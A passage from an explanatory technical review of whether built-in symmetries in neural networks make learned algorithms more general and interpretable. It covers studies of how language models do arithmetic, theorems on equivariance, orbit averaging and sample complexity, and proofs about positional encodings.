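# Do architectural symmetries make learned algorithms more general and more interpretable?

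## Heuristics, algorithms and built-in symmetry

A neural network learns a task by adjusting many numerical weights until its outputs match a set of examples. This procedure doesn't determine how the network gets the right answer. Training may produce one general algorithm, like the column-by-column addition taught in school, or several partial rules that each cover some of the inputs and together cover most of them. Many tasks also have symmetries, which are transformations of the input that change the correct answer in a known way or leave it unchanged. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when shifted to the left. Designers can build such a symmetry into a network's architecture so that it holds before training starts. They hope the network will then generalize further, and some also hope its workings will be easier to understand, but evidence that it generalizes further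 need not show that it is easier to understand.

### How language models add

Arithmetic in language models is an example of a patchwork of partial rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined the internals of four transformer language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or, in this case, entire numbers) through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of thousands of simple units called neurons that processes each position separately. The prompts had four tokens, as in "226 - 68 =", and the model had to supply the result as a fifth.

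The researchers used activation patching to find which components of the model produce the answer. This method replaces an internal value with the value from another input and measures how the output changes. For example, they ran the model on "21 + 17 =" and stored the output of every component. Then they ran it on "226 - 68 =" and replaced the output of a single attention head or MLP with its stored value. If the probability of 158 fell, or the probability of 38 rose, that component mattered. Using 100 prompts for each of the four operations, they identified a circuit, which is the part of a network that carries out a given behaviour. This circuit consists of a few attention heads and the MLPs. The attention heads carry the operands and the operator to the last position, where the middle and later MLPs assemble the answer.

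A circuit should also suffice by itself. To check, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over all arithmetic prompts and computed

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing)),

where NL is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token, and "nothing" is the model with every component averaged out. This quantity, the faithfulness, runs from 0 to 1, and the circuit in Llama3-8B reached 0.96. It measures how much of the correct answer's score survives, on prompts that the model already got right, so it is a little more forgiving than accuracy.

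The same patching, applied to individual neurons, showed that very few of them matter. Keeping 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) in the second half of Llama3-8B, or 3,200 in total for each operation, preserved the high faithfulness. Most of these neurons respond to patterns that a person can name. Some fire when an operand or the result falls in a certain range, others when it leaves a certain remainder or has a certain digit in a certain place, and others when the two operands are equal. The researchers matched a neuron to a pattern when the prompts that excited it most overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts that fit the pattern. By this test, 91% of the neurons matched one or more types of pattern.

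In "226 - 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. By itself it does nothing to separate 158 from 171. Suppose that a second neuron favours results with a 5 in the tens place and a third favours results ending in 8. Of the 31 numbers from 150 to 180, only 158 then gets a boost from all three. None of these neurons subtracts 68 from 226. The answer is simply the token on which the small boosts pile up highest, and Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a bag of heuristics. (Networks that predict planetary motion can work by piecemeal rules too.)

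Experiments that silenced neurons support this reading. When the researchers silenced all neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts of that type fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. Accuracy didn't fall further because several unrelated rules support each answer. When the researchers instead chose neurons separately for each prompt, silencing those whose rules applied reduced accuracy far more than silencing the same number of others. The heuristics also developed gradually over the training of Pythia-6.9B, starting from the first checkpoint with decent arithmetic, and no other mechanism seems to have preceded them. This differs from grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data perfectly. Small networks trained on modular addition can grok, and the Fourier circuits researchers have found in them are much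 closer to a single algorithm than these heuristics are.

There are reasons for caution. Pythia-6.9B solved only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions, and GPT-J did about as badly, so in those two models the circuit explains only the minority of problems they got right. The list of rules came from inspecting neurons, and a long list makes a match more likely. The models also process a number such as 226 as one token, which hides the digit columns that the school method needs.

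These models are old by now (GPT-J dates from 2021, the Llama 3 models from 2024), and later work has changed the picture. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B store the numbers from 0 to 99. They found a generalized helix: the model represents a number a by a value that grows with a, together with its place on several circles,

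cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The circle with period 10 records a number's last digit, and the one with period 2 records whether the number is even. To test this idea, the researchers fitted a helix to GPT-J's activations and patched the fitted version into the model in place of the real activation. This restored the correct answer's score by 7.21 units, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. Adding b to a then amounts to rotating a's position on each circle by the angle for b, like moving the hand of a clock. The researchers could not isolate how the model combines the two helices into a third, and they acknowledge that the model may also use methods other than this "Clock".

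The helix and the bag of heuristics are partly compatible. A neuron that fires for every number ending in 8 is, in effect, detecting a position on the period-10 circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced this connection to 28 neurons in a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The neurons form separate clusters with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each cluster computes the sum modulo its own period. Silencing the 28 neurons cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other neurons in that MLP left it at 86%. These neurons still implement a collection of partial rules, but the rules are organized simply enough to describe in a sentence.

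Other studies have found that models split arithmetic in further ways. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes one pathway for rough magnitude and another for fine detail in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In longer sums, the carry is the hard part. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, when adding three ten-digit numbers, represents the carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column sums to 14 and the units column to 11, so the value carried into the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to the true carry of 1. A small disturbance matters little at 1.51, but at 1.98 it pushes the value past 2 and makes the digit one too high, an error to which school addition is not prone.

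There may be no single answer to whether all this amounts to an algorithm or to heuristics. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that one model can use both heuristics and exact computation, and that its methods do not single out either one.

### Symmetry, and how to build it in

Calendar arithmetic is a convenient source of examples. Consider the question "what month is six months after August?"

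A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. The twelve shifts of the calendar, which move every month forward by 0 to 11 places, form a group. For example, a shift by 5 followed by a shift by 9 is a shift by 2, and a shift by 7 undoes a shift by 5. The orbit of an input is the set of inputs that the group's transformations can turn it into. Under shifts of the starting month, the orbit of "six months after August" contains twelve questions, one for each starting month.

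A function f is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in the group. For example, six months after August is February, and moving the starting month forward by one, to September, also moves the result forward by one, to March. A function is invariant if transforming its input leaves its output unchanged, so that f(g·x) = f(x). For example, the number of months from August to February is six, and it is still six after both months move forward by one.

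An exactly equivariant network that gets one question in an orbit right gets them all right, but it can also get them all wrong, for instance by always answering one month too early. Twelve starting months and twelve offsets make 144 questions, which fall into twelve orbits, one for each offset. The symmetry reduces the facts to be learned from 144 to twelve but doesn't determine those twelve, so the network could still be a smaller bag of heuristics, with a separate rule for every offset. A designer could also build in a second symmetry, that raising the offset by one moves the answer by one month. All 144 questions then form a single orbit and one correct answer fixes the rest, but by that point the designer has more or less solved the task by hand.

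The most direct way to build in a symmetry is to restrict the layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W of weights, and it is equivariant exactly when WP = PW for every matrix P that carries out one of the group's transformations. For shifts of a list of three numbers, with the last number wrapping round to the front, this means each weight must equal its neighbour one step down and to the right, so the rows of W must be (a, b, c), (c, a, b) and (b, c, a). This leaves three free weights out of nine, or n out of n² for a list of length n. The resulting operation is a convolution, which many image-recognition networks use to apply one small filter at every place in the picture. Jegelka and Tahmasebi (2025), in *Recent developments in geometric machine learning*, do the same calculation for all reorderings of a list, which leaves only two free weights, one for the item itself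 and one for the sum over all items.

Designers can also build symmetry into a transformer through its positional encoding. Attention compares the contents of tokens and is largely insensitive to their order, so designers usually add an encoding that supplies information about position. Absolute encodings number the positions, while relative encodings give only the distance between two tokens. Shifting the whole text leaves those distances unchanged, so a relative encoding treats all shifts alike. A network with absolute encodings has to learn from examples that the rule at position 7 also holds at position 8. Addition has roughly this kind of symmetry, because the rule for a column is the same in every column. Writing a zero at the end of both numbers therefore puts a zero at the end of their sum.

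Both devices are close to weight sharing, a broader device that uses the same parameters at several places in a network. A convolution shares weights across positions. A network that works on graphs (points, or nodes, joined by links) shares one update rule across all the nodes, so renumbering the nodes only renumbers the outputs. A looped transformer shares weights across layers by applying the same block repeatedly. This is a symmetry only in a looser sense, because no transformation of the input corresponds to it. Repeating the same step of computation suits procedures such as carrying, which apply one small operation over and over until they finish.

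Designers can also use data augmentation without changing the architecture, adding transformed copies of the training examples so that the network learns the symmetry from them. This is simple, but Jegelka and Tahmasebi note that it does not guarantee invariance everywhere. Another option is to average an ordinary network's outputs over all the transformations in the group. This guarantees invariance, but the amount of computation grows with the size of the group.

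A network may also learn a symmetry that isn't built in. Llama-3.1-8B stores the months on a circle, which matches the geometry of the twelve shifts. But Feucht and colleagues found that it answers the August question by adding 6 and 8 in ordinary base 10 to get 14, then converting 14 into February in later layers, rather than by rotating the circle. It answers 82% of the month questions correctly for offsets of up to a year, and most of its mistakes occur when the count runs past December. An equivariant function could not be right for some starting months and wrong for others at the same offset, so the model's computation lacks the symmetry of its stored months.

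In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The models used a small core of heuristic neurons for all three forms, but they sometimes failed in one form on a calculation they had solved in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the addition and subtraction errors. Training had therefore produced shared neurons, but it did not ensure that every form of a calculation would activate them correctly.

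### What would count as evidence

A network is more general if it stays accurate on a wider range of inputs. The mildest test of this uses held-out inputs similar to the training data. A large enough bag of heuristics can pass this test, as in Llama3-8B, which correctly answers 97% of additions with operands up to 300. A second test transforms the inputs, for instance by rotating images. An architecture that enforces the symmetry exactly guarantees consistency under that transformation, so the informative comparison is with a network that had to learn the symmetry.

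Longer inputs are the hardest test for a patchwork of heuristics, since rules for numbers of one length need not work for another. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of 2025 on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits and writing just the answer. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all lost accuracy as the numbers got longer, while a version of Gemini that could run code did much better. Although the rule for adding is the same at every length, GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. This matches its tokenizer, which splits numbers into groups of three, so the format of the input varies with the number's length.

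Here, a network is more interpretable if a short description of its mechanism predicts what happens when someone intervenes on it. The description should be short because a list of 3,200 neurons and what each one does is accurate but hard to reason with. It should predict the effects of interventions because a network may not use information that can be read from its activations. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applied a strict test to the model Olmo-3-7B. Simple probes could read carries from its activations. Dalton then tried to flip a carry in sums where this should change only one digit of the answer, and counted a success only if the model produced the complete predicted answer. Activation patching never succeeded in 64 attempts. A more refined method, which learns which part of an activation to swap, had a success rate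 of 12.5% at best. The interventions may be at fault, rather than the idea that the model carries, but until someone gets them to work, the description "it carries the one" has not passed this test.

The account of month arithmetic does better. It predicted that the model would output 14 when Feucht and colleagues patched the internal state for "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. In over 60% of such trials, the model gave the predicted number or that number plus 100. Lindsey and colleagues add the useful precaution of fixing the labels for a model's internal features before measuring an intervention's effects. They also report that their tools gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

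Interpretability and generality do not guarantee each other. Errors on long sums show a kind of interpretability without generality. Bie and colleagues attributed 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's to two familiar mistakes, misaligning numbers and carrying incorrectly. Well-structured internal representations do not guarantee generality either. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that in a small Llama model trained on arithmetic, a better internal representation of numbers did not stop accuracy from collapsing on numbers with more digits.

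The gap in the other direction matters more for built-in symmetry, because a network can be symmetric without being interpretable. An equivariant architecture guarantees that when the symmetry transforms an input, the output changes correspondingly. This holds for any weights, including ones nobody can make sense of. Weight sharing does save the interpreter some work, since an account of what happens at one position holds at all of them. But the computation at that position may still be the sum of a few hundred small rules.

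## What proofs say about learning with a built-in symmetry

Suppose a program learns addition modulo 113 by storing examples in a lookup table and guessing whenever a pair is missing. (Addition modulo 113 keeps the remainder after division by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17.) There are 113² = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and the table stores the answers for a random 30% of them, or 3,831. The program doesn't generalize from these examples, so it guesses correctly on only about 1 in 113 of the missing pairs. Any higher accuracy on those pairs has to come from a symmetry that the designer builds into the table.

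The simplest symmetry is that a + b = b + a. The designer can store a single entry for (a, b) and (b, a). The 113 pairs of equal numbers are their own mirror images, and the other 12,656 pairs form 6,328 orbits of two, which makes 6,441 orbits in total. The program can then answer a held-out pair correctly if its mirror image was in the training set. This is true of about 30% of held-out pairs, so held-out accuracy rises from under 1% to about 30%.

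A stronger symmetry is that raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. The orbit of a pair then contains all 113 pairs with the same sum, and there are 113 orbits. On average, 34 pairs from each orbit are in the training set, and the chance that a given orbit has none is less than 1 in 10¹⁷, so a model with this symmetry built in gets practically every held-out answer right. Even 600 random examples, under 5% of the table, would be about enough to include every sum at least once.

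As in the calendar example, if f is equivariant under independent shifts of both inputs, meaning f(a + s, b + t) = f(a, b) + s + t, then all 12,769 input pairs are in one orbit. The single example 0 + 0 = 0 therefore determines the whole function.

This program never learns to add, however accurate it gets. To use the table with 113 entries, it has to compute which orbit a pair belongs to. One way is canonization, which replaces each input with a standard member of its orbit. Shifting (a, b) by s = b gives (a + b, 0), so the program has already done the addition before it looks up the answer. The table only records which answer goes with which sum. When the built-in symmetry is strong enough, the algorithm is designed rather than learned. The mechanism is then easy to understand, but it is no longer evidence of what training finds. The swap symmetry leaves nearly all of the task to be learned,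 so a network that reached 100% accuracy with only that symmetry would have learned most of the rule from training.

### Averaging over orbits

Averaging a finished predictor f over a finite group G with |G| transformations gives the invariant predictor

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g·x), summed over all g in G.

What is left, f⊥ = f − f̄, averages to zero over every orbit. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved that averaging lowers the risk, the expected squared error on new inputs, by exactly the size of this remainder:

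risk(f) − risk(f̄) = E‖f⊥(x)‖².

They assume that the target f* is invariant, that any label noise has mean zero and is independent of the input, and that an input is as likely as its transformed versions. In the proof, the error of f is (f* − f̄) − f⊥. Within an orbit, f* − f̄ is constant and f⊥ averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes and the squared size of the error is the sum of the squared sizes of the two terms.

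The lookup table illustrates the equality. Suppose it gives each pair 113 scores, one for each possible answer. A stored pair gets a 1 for its answer and zeros elsewhere, and an unseen pair gets only zeros. If (3, 5) is stored and (5, 3) is not, their squared errors are 0 and 1. Averaging over the swap gives both pairs a score of ½ for the answer 8, with an error of ¼ each, so the total error falls from 1 to ½. The remainder was +½ on one pair and −½ on the other, and its squares add up to ½, which equals the fall in error. The answer 8 now has the highest score for both pairs, so the table gets both right.

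Squared error can understate how much averaging improves accuracy. Averaging over opposite shifts gives the correct answer a score of about 0.3 on every pair. The risk over all pairs only falls from 0.70 to about 0.49, while accuracy rises from about 30% to almost 100%. A table with one entry per orbit from the start would have no error. Elesedy and Zaidi's equality compares f with its own average, and the gap is larger between f and an invariant predictor that does better than this average.

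For linear regression they also calculated how large the benefit is. With d input variables drawn from a Gaussian distribution, n > d + 1 examples and noise of variance σ², averaging the least-squares fit lowers the risk by an expected

σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1),

where dim A is the number of dimensions of the space of linear rules that the symmetry excludes. Take d = 50 and n = 100. If the answer is invariant to all reorderings of the variables, the only rules left are multiples of their sum, so dim A = 49 and the benefit is σ². If the answer is only invariant to flipping the sign of one variable, dim A = 1 and the benefit is σ²/49. Both benefits shrink as n grows, because an ordinary fit gradually learns the symmetry from the data.

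Tahmasebi and Weber (2025) proved in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* that, under standard conditions, the number of transformations in the average must grow in proportion to the size of the group for exact symmetry, but only with the logarithm of that size for approximate symmetry. For example, ten items have 3,628,800 orderings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 15.

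### How much data a symmetry saves

Lookup tables treat every input as unrelated to every other. Most learners assume some smoothness, so that nearby inputs have similar answers, and for one family of these the saving is known precisely. Kernel ridge regression predicts by a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, with a penalty on functions that vary too much. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved that its error beyond the unavoidable noise shrinks in proportion to

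(σ² · V / n)^(s/(s + d/2)),

where n is the number of examples, s measures the smoothness of the target, and V and d are the volume and dimension of the space of orbits. They also proved that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

A finite group G divides the volume by |G| and does not change the dimension. Each example is then as useful as |G| examples without the symmetry, so invariance under swapping two inputs helps as much as doubling the data. The lookup table gains slightly less. Its 3,831 stored pairs determine the answers for about 6,500 pairs instead of 7,662, because the training set already contained some of the mirror images.

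Continuous groups, such as all rotations, can also lower the dimension, which changes the rate itself. The surface of a sphere has two dimensions. If the answer is invariant to rotation about a fixed axis, it depends only on latitude, so d falls from 2 to 1. For s = 2, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5, so a hundredfold increase in data cuts the error by a factor of about 40 instead of 22.

*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) had earlier obtained the factor |G| for finite groups acting on spheres, but the gain only approaches |G| as the number of examples grows. *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (2025) bounds the error of two-layer networks that are invariant to a finite group, and a single factor in the bound captures the benefit of the symmetry. *When and How to Canonize*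 (2026) compares the bounds for ordinary, canonized and averaged models.

All of these results concern the mildest test of generalization, which is performance on held-out inputs similar to the training data. They don't cover inputs longer than any in training, which have required separate proofs.

### Learning can stay hard

Gradient descent may fail to find a function even when there is enough data to determine it. In *On the hardness of learning under symmetries*, Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024) proved that a known symmetry does not, in general, make neural networks easy to train.

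They used the statistical query model, in which a learner can ask only for averages over the data, not individual examples. It might ask for the average of some function of the input times the label, and it gets each answer to within a tolerance τ. Gradient descent fits this model because a gradient is such an average. The difficulty of a task is the number of queries a learner needs.

Learning yes-or-no functions of n bits takes at least τ²/(2P) queries, where P is the probability that two random inputs fall in the same orbit. More orbits make P smaller and learning harder. If the answer is invariant to every reordering of 50 bits, only the number of ones matters, so there are 51 orbits. The bound for this symmetry grows only like the square root of n. If the answer is invariant only to cyclic shifts, there are more than 2 × 10¹³ orbits, because the symmetry reduces the roughly 10¹⁵ inputs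 by a factor of at most 50. Learning is still infeasible if the learner must handle any function of those orbits. The same arithmetic distinguishes the swap from the opposite shifts in the lookup table.

Because arbitrary functions of the orbits may not be what anyone wants to learn, Kiani and colleagues also studied functions that a small symmetric network can express. One family of these functions takes a graph, counts the nodes whose degree (here, the number of links leaving the node) is in a chosen set, and reports whether the count is odd or even. Renumbering the nodes never changes the answer, and a small graph network with one round of communication between nodes can compute it. Yet the number of queries needed to learn such functions grows exponentially with a power of the number of nodes. A similar bound holds for small networks averaged over a group of moderate size, including simple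 convolutional ones. The symmetry reduces that bound by a factor of |G|², which does little to offset the exponential growth.

Small experiments were consistent with this. Kiani and colleagues trained a graph network on 225 graphs of 15 nodes, labelled by a rule of this kind. The network had more parameters than it needed, but it could not fit even the training set. A convolutional network with 50 inputs fitted its 500 training examples but failed on new ones.

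These worst-case results show that each class contains functions that such learners fail on, but not whether the tasks people care about are among them. The results also depend on the training method. Kiani and colleagues describe a class of invariant polynomials that gradient descent on squared error cannot learn efficiently but a different algorithm can. Still, the odd-or-even rule takes one sentence to state and is perfectly symmetric, so neither a short description nor a built-in symmetry guarantees that training will find the algorithm.

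### Heuristics that respect a symmetry

Averaging also shows how a symmetric network can still be a bag of heuristics, meaning a sum of rules. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so averaging a bag over a group produces an exactly invariant bag of averaged rules.

The effect on each rule depends on the symmetry. For example, a rule for addition modulo 113 might raise the scores of the answers 20 to 40 when a is below 20 and b is between 20 and 40. Averaging over swapping a and b keeps this rule at half strength and adds another, also at half strength, with a and b exchanged. The resulting bag of rules is symmetric and has up to twice as many rules.

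Opposite shifts do more. In each orbit a runs through all 113 values, so a rule that depends only on a, such as "a is even", averages out to the same scores for every pair and can no longer help choose an answer. Rules that depend on both numbers become rules about their sum. For instance, a rule that fires when both a and b are below 10 becomes one that fires when the sum is between 0 and 18, most strongly at 9. This resembles the neuron in Llama3-8B that fires when the result is between 150 and 180. The symmetry removes some heuristics, but the remaining rules about the sum can still be wrong for some sums.

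Only the single orbit rules out different rules on different inputs. To average over independent shifts, the program runs the bag of heuristics on every pair (a + s, b + t), subtracts s + t from each answer and takes the most common result. Suppose the bag is right on only 5% of pairs and its mistakes are spread evenly over the 112 possible wrong offsets. The correct answer then makes up 5% of the results and each wrong answer about 0.85%, so the averaged program is right on every pair. Its behaviour can be described in one line, but it computes each answer by running an inaccurate bag of heuristics 12,769 times, and someone who examined one of those runs would find no addition in it.

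### When invariance forces Fourier weights

In *Harmonics of Learning* (2023), Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a network's invariance to a finite group determines the form of its weights. Each neuron's weights must be a component of the group's Fourier transform, up to multiplication by a constant or, for some groups, a matrix. The ordinary Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves with different frequencies, and every finite group has its own version.

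A list of four numbers is enough to see why. Let one neuron compute

|w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃|,

where the weights may be complex numbers. Suppose that for every list x the output stays the same when the list shifts by one place, with the last number wrapping round to the front. Shifting the list has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so the original and the shifted weights always give outputs of equal size. This is possible only if the shifted weights are the original ones multiplied by some number ρ of size 1. After four shifts the weights are back where they started, so ρ⁴ = 1, and ρ must be 1, i, −1 or −i. Up to a constant factor, the weights are therefore

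(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, i, −1, −i), (1, −1, 1, −1) or (1, −i, −1, i).

These are the four waves that fit on a circle of four positions. Weights such as (1, 2, 0, 0) fail because the list (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1 but its shifted version gives 2.

The same argument applies to addition modulo 113. Write a and b as two lists of 113 zeros, with a single 1 marking the number, and let a neuron compute the squared size of a weighted sum of both lists. If the neuron is invariant to opposite shifts of the two lists, whatever numbers they contain, its weights must be u·e^(2πika/113) for a and v·e^(−2πikb/113) for b, with some whole number k. Its output is then

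|u|² + |v|² + 2|u||v| cos(2πk(a + b)/113 + φ),

where φ is a constant angle. The neuron responds to the sum and to nothing else, through a single wave, and the numbers k, u and v describe all 226 of its weights. This is real progress towards interpretability, and it resembles the Fourier circuits that researchers have found in ordinary networks trained on this task.

The general theorem assumes what Marchetti and colleagues call unitary symmetries. Under this assumption, two settings of the weights that have the same size in every neuron and compute the same function can differ only by a factor of size 1 in each neuron (or by a unitary matrix, for groups in which the order of transformations matters). Single neurons with many common activation functions satisfy this if the weights are complex numbers and the activation acts on the size of the weighted sum. For deeper networks, the proof also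 requires the weight vectors of different first-layer neurons to be orthogonal. In addition, in some region around the output for a blank input, the later layers must add up the neurons with coefficients that are all different and nonzero.

Almost any random choice of coefficients meets the last condition, but the usual way of building in a symmetry does not. Convolutional networks often add up a filter's outputs from all positions with equal weight. For example, if four neurons each read one number of the list, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, the sum of their squared outputs is x₀² + x₁² + x₂² + x₃². This sum is invariant to shifts even though the weights are not waves, because shifting the list only reorders the outputs. Shared weights and equal pooling guarantee the symmetry in this way for any filter, so the theorem does not cover the case that matters most for architecture.

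Even where the theorem applies, it describes only the first layer. The later layers could combine the waves using a bag of heuristics. Marchetti and colleagues note that they don't know whether the theorem extends to attention, and that it doesn't cover the localized wave patterns common in image networks.

A network's weights can sometimes reveal a symmetry group even when the network is only approximately invariant to it. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of signals related by an unknown transformation, with a loss that rewarded equal outputs for both signals. They recovered the group's full multiplication table from the weights. This worked for three groups, two with six elements and one with eight, and usually still worked when the noise had a standard deviation of up to about 0.5.

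Training can also produce such weights without any built-in symmetry. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that an idealized form of gradient descent on a group's complete multiplication table almost surely drives each neuron of an ordinary two-layer network to a single Fourier component. The network trains on every pair of group elements, so the result covers the form of the solution but not its accuracy on unseen pairs.

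### Imposing the wrong symmetry

If a model has a built-in symmetry that the task lacks, its accuracy is limited no matter how much data it is trained on. An invariant classifier has to give every input in an orbit the same label, so it does best by choosing the most common one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* that its error is at least the total probability of the inputs whose label differs from the most common one in their orbit. When the answer is a number, the squared error is at least the variance of the correct answers within each orbit, averaged over the orbits.

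These limits can be severe for a lookup table. Suppose the designer makes an addition table invariant to raising both numbers by the same amount, which is a symmetry of subtraction. Each orbit then contains every possible sum exactly once, so the best possible accuracy is 1 in 113. A subtraction table that ignores the order of its inputs, which is a symmetry of addition, can be right on at most 6,441 of the 12,769 pairs, or 50.4%.

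Wang and colleagues tested their bound on printed digits with a network invariant to quarter turns and reflections, which cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9 when one is an exact rotation of the other. With ten equally common digits, the bound limits accuracy to 90%. The network reached 92.5%, probably because in some fonts a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6. An unconstrained convolutional network reached 96.6%. As predicted, the invariant network's accuracy was lowest on sixes (63%) and nines (76%), and it was above 93% on every other digit.

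A symmetry can also link real inputs to ones that never occur, as when a network treats photographs and their upside-down versions alike but will never be shown an upside-down one. Wang and colleagues call such a symmetry extrinsic. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), which introduced the term, suggested that extrinsic symmetry may help learning, and Wang and colleagues showed that it can also hurt. In their example, four points in space belong to two classes that differ in the sign of the third coordinate. A linear classifier that is invariant to flipping this sign can't use the third coordinate, and with the other two it can classify at most three of the four points correctly.

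With limited data, imposing an incorrect symmetry can still reduce error, so the 2022 paper's claim that it is "necessarily detrimental to learning" is too strong. Like the predictor, the target splits into an invariant part and a remainder, written f⊥ for the predictor and f*⊥ for the target. If transformed inputs are equally likely, orbit averaging replaces an error of E‖f*⊥ − f⊥‖² with one of E‖f*⊥‖², which is exactly the limit for numerical answers given above. Averaging therefore reduces the error when f⊥ is further from f*⊥ than zero is, as can happen when the predictor has mostly fitted noise.

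Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, worked out where the balance tips for one simple family. Their task is to learn a linear map on lists of d numbers arranged in a circle. The true map is equivariant to shifts except for a defect of size ε, measured relative to the equivariant part. An equivariant layer has d free weights and an error of about ε² + σ²d/n, whereas an unconstrained layer has d² weights and an error of about σ²d²/n. The two are equal at

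n* = σ²d(d − 1)/ε².

The imperfect symmetry helps with fewer than n* examples and hurts with more. For d = 12, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives n* = 3,300, and the crossover in simulations came at 3,357. With a defect four times as large (ε = 0.4), the formula gives 206, and the crossover came at 224.

Weights can also be shared only partly, for instance by requiring equivariance to shifts by three places but not by one. Mohammad and colleagues found that, to leading order, this is never the best choice when the defect has no particular structure. The saving in weights and the loss in fit then trade off at a constant rate, so either full sharing or no sharing is always best. Partial sharing was best when most of the defect respected a smaller symmetry. In one such case, it was the best option from about 80 to 2,500 examples.

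Two-layer nonlinear networks showed a similar crossover. With ε = 0.4, the equivariant network had lower error at 800 examples (0.024 against 0.032) but higher error at 3,200 (0.023 against 0.011). A designer would have to know ε in advance to use the formula on real data, but Mohammad and colleagues leave open how to estimate it for datasets such as photo collections.

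## What proofs say about positional encodings and longer inputs

Longer inputs contain positions, and distances between positions, that never occurred in training. How a transformer handles them depends largely on its positional encoding.

### Three ways to score a pair of tokens

How much an attention head copies to position i from position j depends on a score for the pair. To compute the score, the head multiplies the vector xᵢ of the receiving token by a matrix Q and the vector xⱼ of the source token by a matrix K, and takes the dot product of the results. It then converts the scores for all j into weights that add up to 1, with more weight for higher scores. Without a positional encoding (NoPE), the score is

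s(i, j) = Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ,

which depends on the two tokens but not on where they stand. An absolute encoding adds a label, the vector pᵢ, to whatever token stands at position i:

s(i, j) = Q(xᵢ + pᵢ) · K(xⱼ + pⱼ).

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One is the NoPE score, and each of the other three contains at least one label.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, start from a more general form with a separate vector for every pair of positions:

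s(i, j) = Qxᵢ · (Kxⱼ + p(i, j)).

Suppose the task is symmetric under shifts, so that position 3 should affect position 5 as position 4 affects position 6. Then p(i, j) = p(i + t, j + t) for every t. Setting t = −j gives p(i, j) = p(i − j, 0), so the vector depends only on the offset i − j, which makes the encoding relative. With 50 positions, this reduces 2,500 vectors to 99, one for each offset from −49 to 49. This is the same kind of weight sharing that turned a matrix into a convolution, except that here the positions don't wrap round.

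Common relative encodings are simpler than this. T5's adds a learned number to the score, which depends on the range that the distance falls in, and ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance. Rotary encoding rotates Qxᵢ and Kxⱼ by angles proportional to i and j, so the positions affect the score only through their difference.

If no training input has more than five tokens, the absolute label p₆ never affects the training loss, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its random initial value unless something else changes it. A relative encoding learns about distance 1 from every pair of neighbours and can apply what it learned between positions 5 and 6. But distances longer than any in training are also untrained. ALiBi covers them by extending its formula, and T5 by using one number for all distances of 128 or more.

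### Order without an encoding

In a transformer without positional encodings where every position can attend to every other, reordering the input only reorders the outputs (*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, 2025). The output at "bites" is therefore the same in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". But many language models are causal, meaning each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In a causal model, "bites" can attend to "dog" in the first sentence and to "man" in the second, so the output at "bites" can differ between the two.

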